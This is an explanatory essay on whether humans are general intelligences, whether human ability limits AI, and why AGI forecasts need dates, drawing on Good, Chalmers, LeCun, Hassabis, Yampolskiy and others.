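# Whether Human Intelligence Limits AI, and Why Forecasts of General AI Need a Date

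## What are the claims, and what do the terms mean?

General AI, also called artificial general intelligence or AGI, is an AI system that can learn and perform a wide range of tasks. Most people who use the term mean a system with at least the breadth and skill of a human being. Researchers and philosophers have argued since the mid-twentieth century over whether machines can reach that level, whether they can pass it, and how soon.

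The argument involves three disputes. The first is whether human minds are general and whether they set an upper limit for machines. The second is how much a claim that general AI will or will not arrive means if it names no year. The third is whether superhuman AI, meaning here AI that exceeds the best humans in nearly all fields, will arrive before civilisation collapses. The answers are independent, so a person can hold that humans are narrow specialists, that machines will outdo them anyway, and that this is many decades away. People tend to treat the disputes as one because a single short argument bears on all three.

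### The argument and its premises

The neuroscientist and philosopher Sam Harris gave a popular version in a talk of 2016. Harris, in *Can we build AI without losing control over it?*, told his audience that anyone who doubts that superintelligent AI is possible, or thinks it avoidable, must reject one of three assumptions:

1. Intelligence is a matter of information processing in physical systems. Brains consist of atoms and have general intelligence, so other arrangements of atoms could have it too.
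2. People will keep improving their machines, because intelligence is the source of everything they value or the means of protecting it. Only the destruction of civilisation would stop them for good.
3. Humans do not stand at the peak of intelligence, or anywhere near it.

Assumptions 1 and 3 concern whether human intelligence is a ceiling for machines. Machines could not surpass humans if intelligence needed something no machine could have, or if humans were already at the top of the scale. Assumption 2 concerns collapse. Harris (2015) had stated the same condition more briefly in *Can We Avoid a Digital Apocalypse?*, writing that better computers will come unless humanity destroys itself or ends some other way.

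None of the three assumptions includes a date, and Harris left it out on purpose. He held that the rate of progress doesn't matter because any progress eventually leads to the same outcome, and he called it a non sequitur to reply that superintelligence is 50 or 100 years away. He aimed to warn about safety, and a distant danger can still justify early work. As a forecast, though, the argument is equally consistent with superintelligence arriving next year or in the year 3000.

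The idea is much older than the talk. The statistician I. J. Good sketched it in 1962 and gave it its standard form in 1965. *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (Good, 1962) argued from evolution. A human baby is the product of billions of years of evolution, of which only about a million were in human form, so Good thought the main problem was to build a machine with the latent intelligence of a small lizard. A machine with a baby's potential would then cost many times as much, and one with the potential of a baby Newton would cost only a small percentage more than that. The builders could educate such a machine, teach it how it was built and ask it to design a larger and more economical successor.

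Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so he argued that an ultraintelligent machine would design better machines than people can, and an "intelligence explosion" would follow. In a passage that appears in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good's*, he thought it more probable than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century. The century ended without one, which counts against his forecast but not his argument for an intelligence explosion, because no step in that argument depended on a date.

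The philosopher David Chalmers turned Good's reasoning into numbered premises, so that a critic would have to say which one to deny. Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, distinguished three grades of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++" is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. The argument then runs:

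1. Absent defeaters, AI will exist before long.
2. Once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
4. So AI++ will exist before too long, absent defeaters.

Chalmers defines a defeater as anything that prevents intelligent systems, human or artificial, from manifesting their capacity to create intelligent systems. Examples include collapse and a decision not to build. Harris largely dismissed the second possibility, saying that there was "no brake to pull". Chalmers deliberately kept the definition narrow, because the conclusion would have been close to trivial if anything that might prevent superintelligence counted as a defeater.

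Chalmers uses "before long" to mean roughly centuries and "soon after" to mean roughly decades. Critics who think AI has a ceiling can deny any of his three premises, depending on where they place that limit. Someone who thinks no machine could match an average person denies premise 1, and someone who thinks machines could equal humans but go no further denies premise 2. Someone who expects machines to pass the best human and then stall can deny premise 3, which rests on what Chalmers called a proportionality thesis: an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the capacity to design intelligent systems. Superhuman AI requires only premises 1 and 2, so a reader can reject the intelligence explosion and still expect machines to surpass people.

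All of this assumes that a person's intelligence can be compared with a machine's. Chalmers knew that many people doubt this, and he offered a version of the argument that doesn't use the word "intelligence". He started with a capacity that amplifies itself, such as programming ability, since a better programmer can write a still better programming system. He then supposed that another capacity people care about, such as a specific kind of reasoning, rises when programming ability rises. If people can build a system that programs better than they do, both capacities will increase together. This version requires someone to show that the two capacities are linked, and Chalmers granted that the link may be weak for some capacities, such as wisdom.

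### General at what, and compared with whom?

Definitions of general AI differ over how broad a system's abilities must be. Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, has described AGI as a system that can do pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do. *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (2026) objects that this leaves out physical tasks such as locomotion, and a robot that cannot cross a room seems to fall short of human breadth. Other definitions emphasize learning. In 2015, Harris defined general intelligence as the ability to learn new concepts and use them in unfamiliar contexts. A system could do many familiar tasks well and still do poorly by that standard. Hassabis and Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, disagree about whether human intelligence is itself general, as The Decoder reported in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence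 "complete BS"*.

Definitions also differ in the level of ability they require. "Human-level AI" matches humans across cognitive tasks, and "superhuman AI" exceeds the best humans, in one field or in nearly all. Both terms remain imprecise until the writer specifies which humans are being used for comparison.

The lowest standard in common use is the ability of a typical adult. Chalmers uses "AI" in this sense. *From AGI to ASI* (2026), by Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, most of them at Google DeepMind, uses "AGI" for a system at roughly the median human level on most cognitive tasks. Co-author Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses "minimal AGI" for an agent that can handle the cognitive tasks most people typically perform, according to The Decoder. *A Definition of AGI* (2025), by Hendrycks and colleagues, sets a somewhat higher standard, the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated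 adult, which they check with the kinds of test that psychologists give to people.

The best individual is a higher standard, but the term is ambiguous. It can mean the most able single person, such as the mathematician John von Neumann, Harris's example, or the record holder in each field. Chalmers's "AI+" uses the first meaning. Good's ultraintelligent machine has to meet the second, since it must outdo any person at every intellectual activity. Legg's "full AGI", which covers exceptional feats such as new scientific theories and symphonies, also requires a range of abilities that hardly any one person has had. Good thought that building the equivalent of a baby Newton would cost little more than building the equivalent of an ordinary baby. If he was right, the typical adult and the best individual are close together as standards, and a system that meets one should soon meet the other.

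The highest bar is humanity together with its tools. Fortune (2026) describes the superintelligence that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, talks about as AI smarter than all humans combined. "Combined" is hard to define, because billions of minds do not add up to one large mind. Genewein and colleagues give a version we could at least imagine testing. Their artificial superintelligence (ASI) must reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years, and do so in perhaps a tenth of the time or less.

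They also restrict the experts to the technology of 2010, because better tools would make people more capable and so raise the bar. In the extreme case, people could match a superintelligence at any task by building one and giving it the task. Chalmers also fixed the bar at the human standards of his day.

An AI system can be better than one group of people at multiplying long numbers and worse than another. *Efficient numeracy in language models through single-token number embeddings* (2025) reports how often language models got the first 15 significant digits of an answer exactly right. On multiplication, OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 97.8% at maximum reasoning effort and 14.2% at minimum. Hardly any adult could solve one of these problems in their head, so at maximum effort the model was far better than the typical unaided adult. It was still worse than a person with a computer, because ordinary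 arithmetic software is more accurate. How it would compare with a champion mental calculator depends on the time allowed.

The phrase "better than the average human at cognitive tasks" therefore leaves open which humans, which tasks, and what conditions of access and effort are meant (Aguilera Briones, 2026). In *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, Aguilera Briones examined the claim that current AI systems are already AGI because they outperform a well-educated adult on many cognitive tasks. He judged it by five families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim held only under the family based on task performance. It did not hold under the three based on depth and breadth of ability, psychological test profiles, and efficiency in learning new skills. It was left undecided under the economic family, for lack of evidence that the systems were replacing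 labour. Aguilera Briones chose the definitions and did the scoring alone, so the exercise is an illustration, not a measurement. It does show how two people can agree on everything a system does and still disagree on whether general AI has arrived.

In *The Relativity of AGI*, Majumdar (2026) argues that "human-level" has no fixed reference point because people vary so much in ability, schooling and access to tools. In his view, the phrase makes a sociological comparison and cannot define anything. This objection is fair when the phrase is used alone, but it is much weaker against a claim that names the people, the tasks and the tools, because anyone can check such a claim. Majumdar similarly holds that a claim about AGI has no definite meaning until it specifies the tasks, the measure of success and the resources.

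### Three meanings of "ceiling"

Good used the word "ceiling" in 1962. He wrote that machines might turn out to be merely "fantastically useful". In that case they would search information, translate, and produce music and poetry at great speed, but most of their work would look uninspired by the standards of gifted humans. He thought it "odds on" that no such ceiling existed. Today, people may mean any of three things by a ceiling.

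*Impossible in principle* means that no machine of any design could pass the level in question. Chalmers imagines an opponent who says that humans lie at a limit point in the space of possible intelligences, as clever as any system could be. Some limit presumably exists, since the laws of physics restrict every computer. Genewein and colleagues describe a theoretical one called AIXI, a mathematical agent that gets the highest possible average score over all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. Legg and the computer scientist Marcus Hutter proposed that average as a measure of universal intelligence. No computer can run AIXI exactly, so real systems can only approach it from below. The open question is whether any limit lies at the human level, since a limit far above that would not prevent machines from surpassing humans.

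*Unreachable by a given method.* One method may fail to reach a level of intelligence that another can reach. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it to yield more intelligent systems. His examples of methods that may not be extendible are ordinary reproduction and brain emulation. Reproduction creates human-level intelligence, but doing it better does not produce geniuses. Emulating a brain on a computer might also reach the human level, but past a certain point, a more faithful copy would not be more intelligent. LeCun's view that language models will not lead to AGI is a claim about one method, so he can hold it without thinking that no machine can match human intelligence.

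The builders' own abilities may also limit AI. Chalmers mentions the possibility that humans can create intelligence up to the human level but no higher. Good had earlier joked that the limit on machines might last until artificially bred human geniuses worked on the problem.

In the sense of "not yet reached", "ceiling" means only the current record. Good noted in 1962 that programs could play draughts and prove elementary theorems but had not produced much really original thought. He was describing the programs of the day, and a few pages later he bet against a ceiling. GPT-5's 14.2% is the same kind of record, and a change of setting was enough to change it.

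Each meaning needs different evidence. Arguments from physics or the theory of computation can be evidence about what is impossible in principle. To judge the limits of a method, one needs to know how it works and how its results change as people extend it. A test score shows only what one system did on one occasion. A long run of poor scores may make a limit more likely, but it doesn't show which kind of limit it is.

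### Two kinds of "time horizon"

"Time horizon" has two unrelated uses in writing about AI. When Harris called referring to the time horizon a non sequitur, he meant the date by which people expect superintelligence. A clearer name for this is *forecast horizon*, the date or period by which a forecast says an event will have happened, such as "by 2050" or "within centuries".

An AI system's *task horizon* is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that it completes at a given success rate. The research group METR and other organisations that test AI models call this measure of ability the "time horizon". If a system succeeds half the time at programming jobs that take a skilled person four hours, its task horizon at 50% success is four hours, even if the system finishes in ten minutes. Its task horizon at 80% success would normally be shorter, because it would have to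 be more reliable, so a task horizon is incomplete without its success rate.

A task horizon describes an existing system, but forecasters extrapolate the growth of task horizons to estimate a forecast horizon, which describes an event that has not happened. To get a date for general AI this way, they must also judge that the trend will continue and decide what length of task, on what range of work, is long enough to count as general AI.

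## Are humans general intelligences?

Most definitions of general AI use humans as the example of a general intelligence. In December 2025, two leading AI researchers disagreed publicly about whether humans are one. LeCun said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist. He argued that the phrase refers to human-level intelligence, and that human intelligence is highly specialised. Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and that brains are "extremely general", as The Decoder reported.

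Both accept that any finite mind must specialise to some degree, and both expect machines to match human ability eventually. They disagree about what a mind must be able to learn to count as "general", and how much time and memory it may use.

### Counting what a brain could learn

LeCun's best-known argument counts the tasks that a brain might have to learn. He gave a version of it in 2019, in the AI Podcast's *Yann LeCun*. About one million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose that each fibre is either active or inactive. The brain then receives one million bits at a time, and these can form 2^1,000,000 different patterns. Now suppose that someone has to recognise certain patterns, answering yes when one of them appears and no otherwise. A rule that assigns a yes or a no to every pattern is a Boolean function. Each pattern can get either answer, so there are 2^(2^1,000,000)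 such functions. (In the interview LeCun said 2^1,000,000, which is the number of patterns.)

A brain can represent very few of these functions. LeCun has put the limit at about 2^(3.2 × 10^15). The exponent is the number of bits needed to describe 10^14 synapses, the connections between neurons, at 32 bits each. Each setting of those bits produces at most one function. The exponent is negligible beside 2^1,000,000, which is about 10^301,030. LeCun concluded that humans are "ridiculously specialized".

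The arithmetic is sound, but by the same count no machine that anyone could build is general either. To be able to represent every function of this kind, a device would need to store an answer for each pattern, which would take about 10^301,030 bits, and the observable universe contains only roughly 10^80 atoms. A language model with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each has 1.6 × 10^13 bits, which is 1/200 of LeCun's figure for the brain, so by this measure the model is more specialised than the brain. LeCun accepts that the point applies to machines. In an interview published as *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), he said that no system could solve every problem in the world. The count is therefore an objection to calling anything general, and we can't use it to decide whether people are narrower than machines.

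The counting argument also treats every function as equally important. Nearly all functions have no pattern, so the only way to specify one is to list its answers. No learner could do better than memorise that list, and nobody has a use for it. Programs of up to 1,000 bits can compute fewer than 2^1,001 functions, which is far below the brain's limit. Counting these functions therefore doesn't settle whether a person could learn all of them.

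LeCun thinks people overlook their limits because they cannot imagine tasks beyond their comprehension. He compared those tasks to heat. Physicists describe a gas by a few quantities, such as pressure and temperature, and treat everything else about its molecules as entropy. The molecules might be moving in a highly structured way that people are not equipped to perceive. This possibility is hard to rule out, but it is weak evidence for his view because nobody can say what the structure is.

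### Tasks that people cannot learn

In the same interview, LeCun gave a thought experiment that is easier to assess. A surgeon cuts a baby's optic nerve and inserts a device that shuffles the fibres into a random but fixed order. The brain still receives all the visual information, but in the wrong places. LeCun was sure that the child would never learn to see as well as other people. Neurons in the visual cortex connect mainly to their neighbours, which works because neighbouring points in the world tend to be related. After the operation, signals from neighbouring points would arrive in distant parts of the cortex, whose neurons are not connected to one another.

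This is better evidence than the count because some machines could learn the task. An artificial neural network in which every first-layer unit connects to every pixel learns equally well whatever order the pixels are in, as long as that order never changes. So the visual cortex relies on an assumption about space that another kind of learner doesn't need. But nobody has performed the operation, and the example depends on LeCun's judgement of how far an infant's brain could adapt. The assumption also holds for almost anything a person might look at, including X-rays and chess diagrams. A brain that relies on it has therefore specialised in the physical world, which is a much wider field than human survival.

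The AI researcher François Chollet gave more familiar cases in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), which Yampolskiy (2021) quotes at length in *On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence*. People cannot handle spaces of four or more dimensions, have trouble planning more than a few years ahead, and lack the working memory to multiply ten-digit numbers. Chollet also cites an experiment by MacGregor and Ormerod on the travelling salesperson problem, which involves finding the shortest route through a set of cities. When the goal is changed to finding the *longest* route, people perform severely worse, and do less well than one of the simplest methods, which is always going to the farthest unvisited city.

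I find the route puzzle the hardest of these cases to explain away.

Both versions of the problem use the same map and require the same amount of memory, and a program that compares routes one at a time can switch between them by reversing the comparison. But one goal suits human perception better than the other. In a talk covered by Hindustan Times' *Human race years away from artificial general intelligence*, LeCun listed route planning among the things humans are terrible at, which puts the point too strongly. People cope with one version and fail at the other, as one would expect of a specialised ability.

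Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville, uses such cases in what he presents as a proof that humans are not general intelligences. He defines an agent as general if it can learn anything that another agent can learn. He sorts tasks into those that are easy for people, such as walking, those that are hard, such as playing the violin, and those that no human could learn efficiently. His examples of the last kind include estimating a person's face from their voice, recovering a password from the sound of typing, and telling from a picture of the retina whether someone smokes. Narrow AI systems had already done all three. To show that a task is out of human reach, he suggests estimating how fast an average person processes information and showing that even 120 years would be too short to learn the task. He does not do this calculation for any of his examples.

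The proof succeeds only because the definition is demanding. A single skill that some other agent can learn and people can't disqualifies humans, and the same test would disqualify almost any machine. Yampolskiy accepts this and concludes that general AI and superintelligence are the same thing, with human-level AI below them. He adds that, by definition, the debate over how quickly superintelligence would follow general AI "resolves to hard takeoff", meaning a very rapid jump. But a definition cannot determine how fast progress happens. Under his usage, the old question becomes how long it would take to get from human-level AI to general AI. Chalmers avoided this problem by giving each stage its own premise.

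Many examples of human weakness concern how *well* people do something, which is different from how many things they can learn. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder, LeCun and Shwartz-Ziv argue that Magnus Carlsen, widely considered the greatest chess player ever, is not good at chess compared with the best computers, and seems so only by human standards. They cite Moravec's paradox, the observation that chess is easier than walking for computers, while the reverse is true for people. The paradox is good evidence that evolution made people much better at some things than at others. Yet Carlsen did learn chess, as hundreds of millions of people have. It would be odd to call a mind narrow if it could learn an enormous range of tasks, even if it were the best at none of them.

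### The No Free Lunch theorem

LeCun also appeals to a mathematical result, the No Free Lunch theorem, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Under this theorem, all search methods perform equally well when averaged over every possible problem. A small example shows why a related result holds for learning. Two bits give four possible inputs, so there are 16 yes/no functions of two bits. A learner sees the correct answers for three of the inputs and has to predict the fourth. Two of the 16 functions fit what it has seen, and they give opposite answers for the fourth input, so any prediction is right for one and wrong for the other. Averaged over all 16 functions, every learner therefore scores 50% on the fourth input.

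A learner can do better only if it favours some functions over others and the ones it favours come up more often. LeCun told Manyika that any learning system can therefore learn only a small number of tasks efficiently, and that no intelligence can be completely general. Hassabis concedes that a finite system has to specialise to some extent in the kind of problem it is learning.

How much specialisation is necessary depends on the problems. Chollet pointed out that the theorem gives every possible problem equal weight, although real problems are not equally common. The laws of physics make some patterns far more common than others. Research by Lin, Tegmark and colleagues in 2017 suggests that neural networks succeed partly because symmetry and locality give data from the natural world a simple mathematical form. A learner that assumes such regularities will do badly on most of the 2^(2^1,000,000)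 functions but may still do well on nearly every problem it encounters.

Goldfeder and colleagues use resource limits to argue for a stronger conclusion. If a system spreads a finite amount of energy over infinitely many tasks, each task gets almost nothing, so a system that concentrates on a few will beat it. This would follow if every task needed separate effort, but skills overlap. Someone who has learned arithmetic can use it in a shop and in a laboratory. Yampolskiy errs in the opposite direction, claiming that an AI system could escape the theorem by choosing among many algorithms. But a procedure for choosing algorithms is itself an algorithm, so the theorem applies to it too.

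Legg and Hutter's measure of universal intelligence (2007), the average that AIXI maximises, drops the equal weighting:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, and the sum runs over all computable environments. V(π, μ) is the agent's expected total reward in that environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates the environment. An environment with a 10-bit program has a weight of about one in a thousand, and one with a 20-bit program about one in a million. Environments without any pattern need long programs and get very little weight, so agents can get very different scores.

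Nobody knows what a human would score on Υ. No program can calculate K for every environment, and K's value also depends on the programming language. Goldfeder and colleagues reject Υ as a definition of general AI because no system with finite resources could perform strongly in all computable environments. That would be a fair objection to a pass mark, but Υ is a scale on which every agent has some score, and one agent can be more general than another without a perfect score.

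### Can a brain learn anything, given enough time?

Hassabis accused LeCun of confusing universal intelligence with general intelligence. He argued that a system is general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He had in mind the Turing machine, an idealised computer with unlimited memory that can run any program, and he described human brains and today's large AI models as approximations of it. Elon Musk sided with Hassabis.

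Goldfeder and colleagues replied that they were not confusing the two, because humans have neither. They doubted that brains are even approximately Turing machines, and thought it would matter little if they were. They argued that people, with finite memory, time and attention, can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems, and feel general because they cannot perceive their own blind spots.

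This reply is correct about time. We can't infer how long a system will take from its ability to compute anything. A home computer from 1980 would also be an approximate Turing machine if someone kept adding storage, but nobody would call it generally intelligent.

Learning a program is also much harder than running one. Anybody patient enough can follow written instructions, but a learner has to find the right procedure from examples. In principle, it could test every possible program against the data. If the right program were 100 bits long, about the length of 13 characters of text, it would be one of around 10^30 candidates. A machine that checked a billion of them per second would need roughly 3,000 times the age of the universe. Real learners succeed because they start with good assumptions about where to look, and those assumptions are a form of specialisation.

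In the 1950s, Allen Newell and Herbert Simon wrote a program called the General Problem Solver. According to LeCun, they believed it could solve any problem that could be stated as a search with a way to check the answer, but they didn't realise that for most interesting problems the search takes far too long.

Hassabis also made an argument that does not rely on unlimited time. People evolved as hunter-gatherers, yet they invented chess, science and the Boeing 747. LeCun had said that humans are bad at chess because they lack the memory to explore enough lines of play. Hassabis thought it more remarkable that such a brain could invent the game at all, and play it as well as Carlsen does. These achievements are evidence of real breadth, because evolution did not select anyone for designing aircraft, so the abilities it did select must extend far beyond their original uses. How far is less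 clear, since a list of human achievements leaves out everything that people could not achieve or never thought of.

LeCun and Hassabis assume different tasks and different limits on resources, which Majumdar wants every claim about AGI to specify. LeCun gives every function equal weight and allows only the brain's own synapses, so humans score close to zero on generality. Hassabis's comparison with Turing machines removes the limits on resources, so humans could learn anything computable. Judged on the problems that arise in the world and the time people have to solve them, humans fall in between, as broad learners with some large gaps.

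Majumdar leans towards LeCun's side and calls human competence an adaptation to a narrow range of tasks. He also explains that general AI could not mean a system that solves every problem, because some problems are undecidable, meaning no algorithm can solve every case of them. Anyone who excludes those problems from the definition has to specify which ones remain, and what counts as general AI then depends on that list.

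### Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence

Goldfeder and colleagues want AI researchers to give up general AI as their goal. They think a good definition of it should describe something feasible, be consistent and allow people to measure progress, and they find that the usual definitions fail. Definitions that cover every computable task describe something infeasible, while those that use humans as the model of generality are inconsistent because humans are not general. OpenAI's definition, which requires systems to outperform humans at most economically valuable work, is hard to assess because the set of tasks keeps growing.

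They propose Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence (SAI) instead. An SAI system could adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and to do useful tasks that humans can't. They measure it by how quickly it learns new skills. They expect the best results from specialised systems, with AlphaFold, which predicts the structure of proteins, as the model. They say the AI that folds our proteins should not be the AI that folds our laundry, because training one system on several tasks can make it worse at each of them when the tasks compete for its capacity.

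That is a reasonable case for building specialists, but a less persuasive one against broad systems, given two concessions in the paper. Learning several tasks together can help when the tasks share a structure, and a broad system might match a specialist by sending each problem to a different internal component. A system that did this for enough tasks would count as general AI under most definitions.

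SAI is also at least as broad a goal as general AI. A system that could learn to beat humans at everything humans do would need at least human breadth, and the proposal avoids contradicting itself mainly by not calling that breadth "general". Measuring the speed of learning still requires choosing tasks, because a system may learn one skill quickly and another slowly. Goldfeder and colleagues say that tasks outside the human range must have utility, but they don't define utility. Two laboratories could therefore test the same systems on different tasks and rank them differently.

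Goldfeder and colleagues' emphasis on learning is still useful, though not new. Chollet had already proposed measuring intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what it knows at the start and how much experience it gets. He wanted to compare AI with human intelligence, but Goldfeder and colleagues prefer not to because they fear that human baselines would limit research to tasks that people happen to be good at.

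### Evidence from psychology, animals and culture

Psychologists have long used "general intelligence" as a technical term. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (2026) calls it surprising that AI researchers have debated the subject largely without referring to psychologists' work on it. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, whether the tests involve words, numbers or shapes. Factor analysis, a statistical method, extracts the component that the scores share, which psychologists call *g*. In the simplest model, a person's score on each test is a multiple of *g* plus a part specific to that test. If the multiples for two tests are 0.8 and 0.7 on a standard scale, the model predicts a correlation between them of 0.8 × 0.7, or 0.56.

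*g* doesn't prove that human minds are general, because it describes differences between people and depends on tests that people can take. If a test included a puzzle in five-dimensional space that nobody could solve, everyone would score zero on it. Those scores wouldn't vary, so they couldn't correlate with anything, and the puzzle would have no effect on *g*. Chollet observed that test designers leave such items out anyway because including them would be pointless. Designers also judge whether a test is valid by how well it predicts things that people value, such as success at school. A high *g* means that someone does well compared with other people over a range of human tasks, which doesn't show that humans can do tasks outside that range.

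The same problem arises when researchers test language models on many benchmarks and treat high scores across them as evidence of general intelligence. Chollet objects that developers can train a model to do well at particular tasks if they have enough data. *On the Measure of a Model* (2025) recommends judging models by the breadth of their performance, without assuming that a single inner quality called intelligence produces it. That is a sensible way to judge humans too, but someone still has to decide which tasks to include.

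Other animals can do some things that humans can't. Yampolskiy describes dolphins, elephants, mice and humans as general over different but overlapping sets of abilities. For example, no other animal can learn chess, and no human can learn to speak an animal's language. Goldfeder and colleagues give the example of echolocation. The mathematician Richard Hamming observed that dogs can smell odours and hear sounds that people can't, and asked why anyone should be surprised if there were also thoughts that people can't think.

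However, most of these examples involve the senses, and people can often work around a missing sense. Instruments convert ultrasound and infrared light into signals that people can hear or see. Some blind people have learned to find objects by listening to echoes of their tongue clicks, though much less precisely than bats do. Hamming's comparison makes unthinkable thoughts seem possible but doesn't include an example of one. The physicist David Deutsch denies that there are any, because he believes humans can explain anything that can be explained.

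Culture may be the main reason that humans can do so many different things. Bakshi (2026), in *What General Intelligence Requires*, draws on the anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who argues that humans are distinctive because they copy one another accurately enough for knowledge to build up over generations. On Henrich's account, the intelligence that adapts to the world belongs more to the group's "collective brain" than to any individual. Copying also saves people most of the work of finding solutions themselves. A child can learn long multiplication in a few weeks because somebody discovered the method centuries ago.

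On this view, Hassabis's best examples are better evidence about humanity than about a single brain. No individual could have produced a 747 without thousands of other people and several centuries of physics. Yampolskiy notes that one person can learn only a small part of what humans know how to do, and that people cannot easily transfer their skills to each other. Developers could, in theory, combine many skills in one AI system.

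### What follows for AI

Whether general AI already exists depends partly on whether humans are the standard. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026), in the *Nature* commentary *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, answered yes. They assumed that humans have general intelligence and set aside the view that nobody does, which they considered coherent but remote from most discussion of AI. A University of California article by Johnson describes the three levels of evidence they used. The first is basic literacy and adequate conversation, the second includes gold-medal results in olympiads and PhD-level problem solving in several fields, and the third is revolutionary scientific breakthroughs, which few humans achieve. They judged that the best language models had reached the first two levels and did not require the third.

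They concluded that general AI exists "by reasonable standards", as quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*, but critics dispute those standards. Goldfeder and colleagues think language is not enough, and cite Steve Wozniak's test of whether a machine could walk into an unfamiliar kitchen and make a cup of coffee. *Turing cycles* (2026) criticises the commentary for treating "general intelligence" and "artificial general intelligence" as the same thing. Even people who agree that humans are general can still disagree about whether AI is. Hassabis also considers humans general, but he said in January 2026 that current systems were "nowhere near" human-level AGI, according to Fortune.

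If humans are specialised, human ability is a poor definition of generality. It remains a useful reference point, because people mostly want AI to do work that matters to people, and because humans are the only example of general intelligence that researchers can study. But a system that matched humans at everything would also share their trouble with thinking in four dimensions and finding longest routes. A system with different strengths could be more useful or more dangerous, and still fail a test of human-level ability. Yampolskiy notes that an AI system can be dangerous without being general if it is better than humans in a few strategic domains.

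Human specialisation also gives no reason to expect machines to stop at the human level. LeCun has "no question" in his mind that machines will eventually be as intelligent as humans in all domains, and Chollet saw no prior reason to treat human efficiency as an upper bound. The limits in their examples come from the size of human working memory, the wiring of the visual cortex and what helped human ancestors survive. Finite resources force machines to specialise too, so they might remain weak for a long time at things people find easy, but those weaknesses would not limit what they can do in other areas.

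Hassabis's position does not imply that human intelligence limits AI either. If brains are approximate Turing machines, a human with unlimited time and memory could learn any computable task that a computer could. But the computer could learn in an afternoon what would take the human a thousand years.

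## Is there a reason in principle why machines could not exceed humans?

A few philosophers and scientists doubt that computers could even equal human minds. John Searle and Ned Block argued that a computer could emulate a brain and still have no mind. Chalmers sets their objection aside by judging intelligence purely by behaviour, since a machine that produced superhuman results would transform the world whether or not it understood them. The physicist Roger Penrose argued that the brain relies on quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce. If he is right, engineers could still try to build devices that use those processes. A final objection is that a non-physical mind influences the brain. Chalmers sees little evidence for this, though he doesn't consider the matter entirely settled.

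Someone who accepts that machines could equal humans needs a separate reason to think they would stop there.

### From equalling humans to surpassing them

Chalmers's case for the move from AI, at the average human level, to AI+, above the best human, has three steps:

1. If AI exists, people will have produced it by an extendible method, one that they can easily improve.
2. They will soon be able to extend that method.
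3. Extending it will produce AI+.

Chalmers thinks steps 2 and 3 follow from the definition of "extendible", so only step 1 needs support. Programmers can improve almost any program. Developers who reached AI through machine learning could refine the learning algorithm or run it for longer, and those who used artificial evolution could do the same. Brain emulation is less clearly extendible, but he thinks emulations would still help. People could run them on faster hardware, link them in clusters, modify them, or study them to learn how brains work, and so find a method they could extend.

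Step 3 is less automatic than Good suggests, because an improved system could end up between the average person and the most intelligent one. Good thought that gap was small, and comparisons between people support him. Von Neumann's brain had the same basic design as anyone else's, and human brains vary little in size and energy use. Modest changes to a working design can evidently cover the whole human range, and it is hard to see why further changes would stop working at exactly the level of the most intelligent person so far.

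The AI researcher Drew McDermott objected that no method is extendible without limit. In a reply to his critics, Chalmers pointed out that AI that exceeds human intelligence (AI+) requires only a small extension. Humans might be at a local maximum, where every small change to the design makes it worse. Chalmers considers this unlikely because minds can vary in an enormous number of ways, and small changes in all of them would have to make the design worse. Designers can also jump to a very different design, whereas evolution has to get there through a series of creatures that all survive.

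Selmer Bringsjord is one of the few critics who place a barrier to AI at the human level. He holds that humans can do things that no Turing machine can, and that AI systems cannot go beyond Turing machines. Chalmers finds little reason to believe the first claim. If it were true, some natural process in the brain would have to be responsible, and engineers might be able to use that process too. If it is false, humans belong to the same computational class as mice and apes, so intelligence can vary widely within one class.

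### Brains and computers as physical devices

Brains and computers differ most in the properties below. The figures are approximate.

| | Human brain | Computers |
|---|---|---|
| Signal speed | At most 120 metres per second | 200,000 kilometres per second in optical fibre |
| Switching rate | At most a few hundred signals per second from each neuron | A few billion cycles per second |
| Size | 1.3 litres | From one chip to a large building |
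| Power | 20 watts | 1,000 watts for one high-end AI chip, 100 million or more for a large data centre |
| Memory | 10^14 synapses, with about four items in mind at once | As much as the owner buys |
| Copying | Not possible | Minutes to hours |

Signal speed limits how large a mind can be before communication between its parts becomes too slow. The fastest nerve signals take just over a thousandth of a second to cross a brain 15 centimetres long. Light in an optical fibre travels about 250 kilometres in that time, so a machine that wide could, in theory, pass signals from end to end as quickly as a brain does.

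Transistors switch roughly ten million times faster than neurons, which shows that much faster components are possible than those in the brain. It doesn't show that a computer could think ten million times faster, because the brain's 86 billion neurons work at the same time and each does more than a transistor does.

The brain uses far less power than AI hardware. One AI chip uses as much power as 50 brains, and a 100-megawatt data centre uses as much as five million. That makes machine intelligence expensive, but a company can buy more electricity, while a person can't increase their brain's power supply.

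Storage is a smaller obstacle. At LeCun's 32 bits per synapse, a brain's connections would take up 400 terabytes, or about twenty large hard disks. Nobody knows whether that is the right way to measure what a brain stores.

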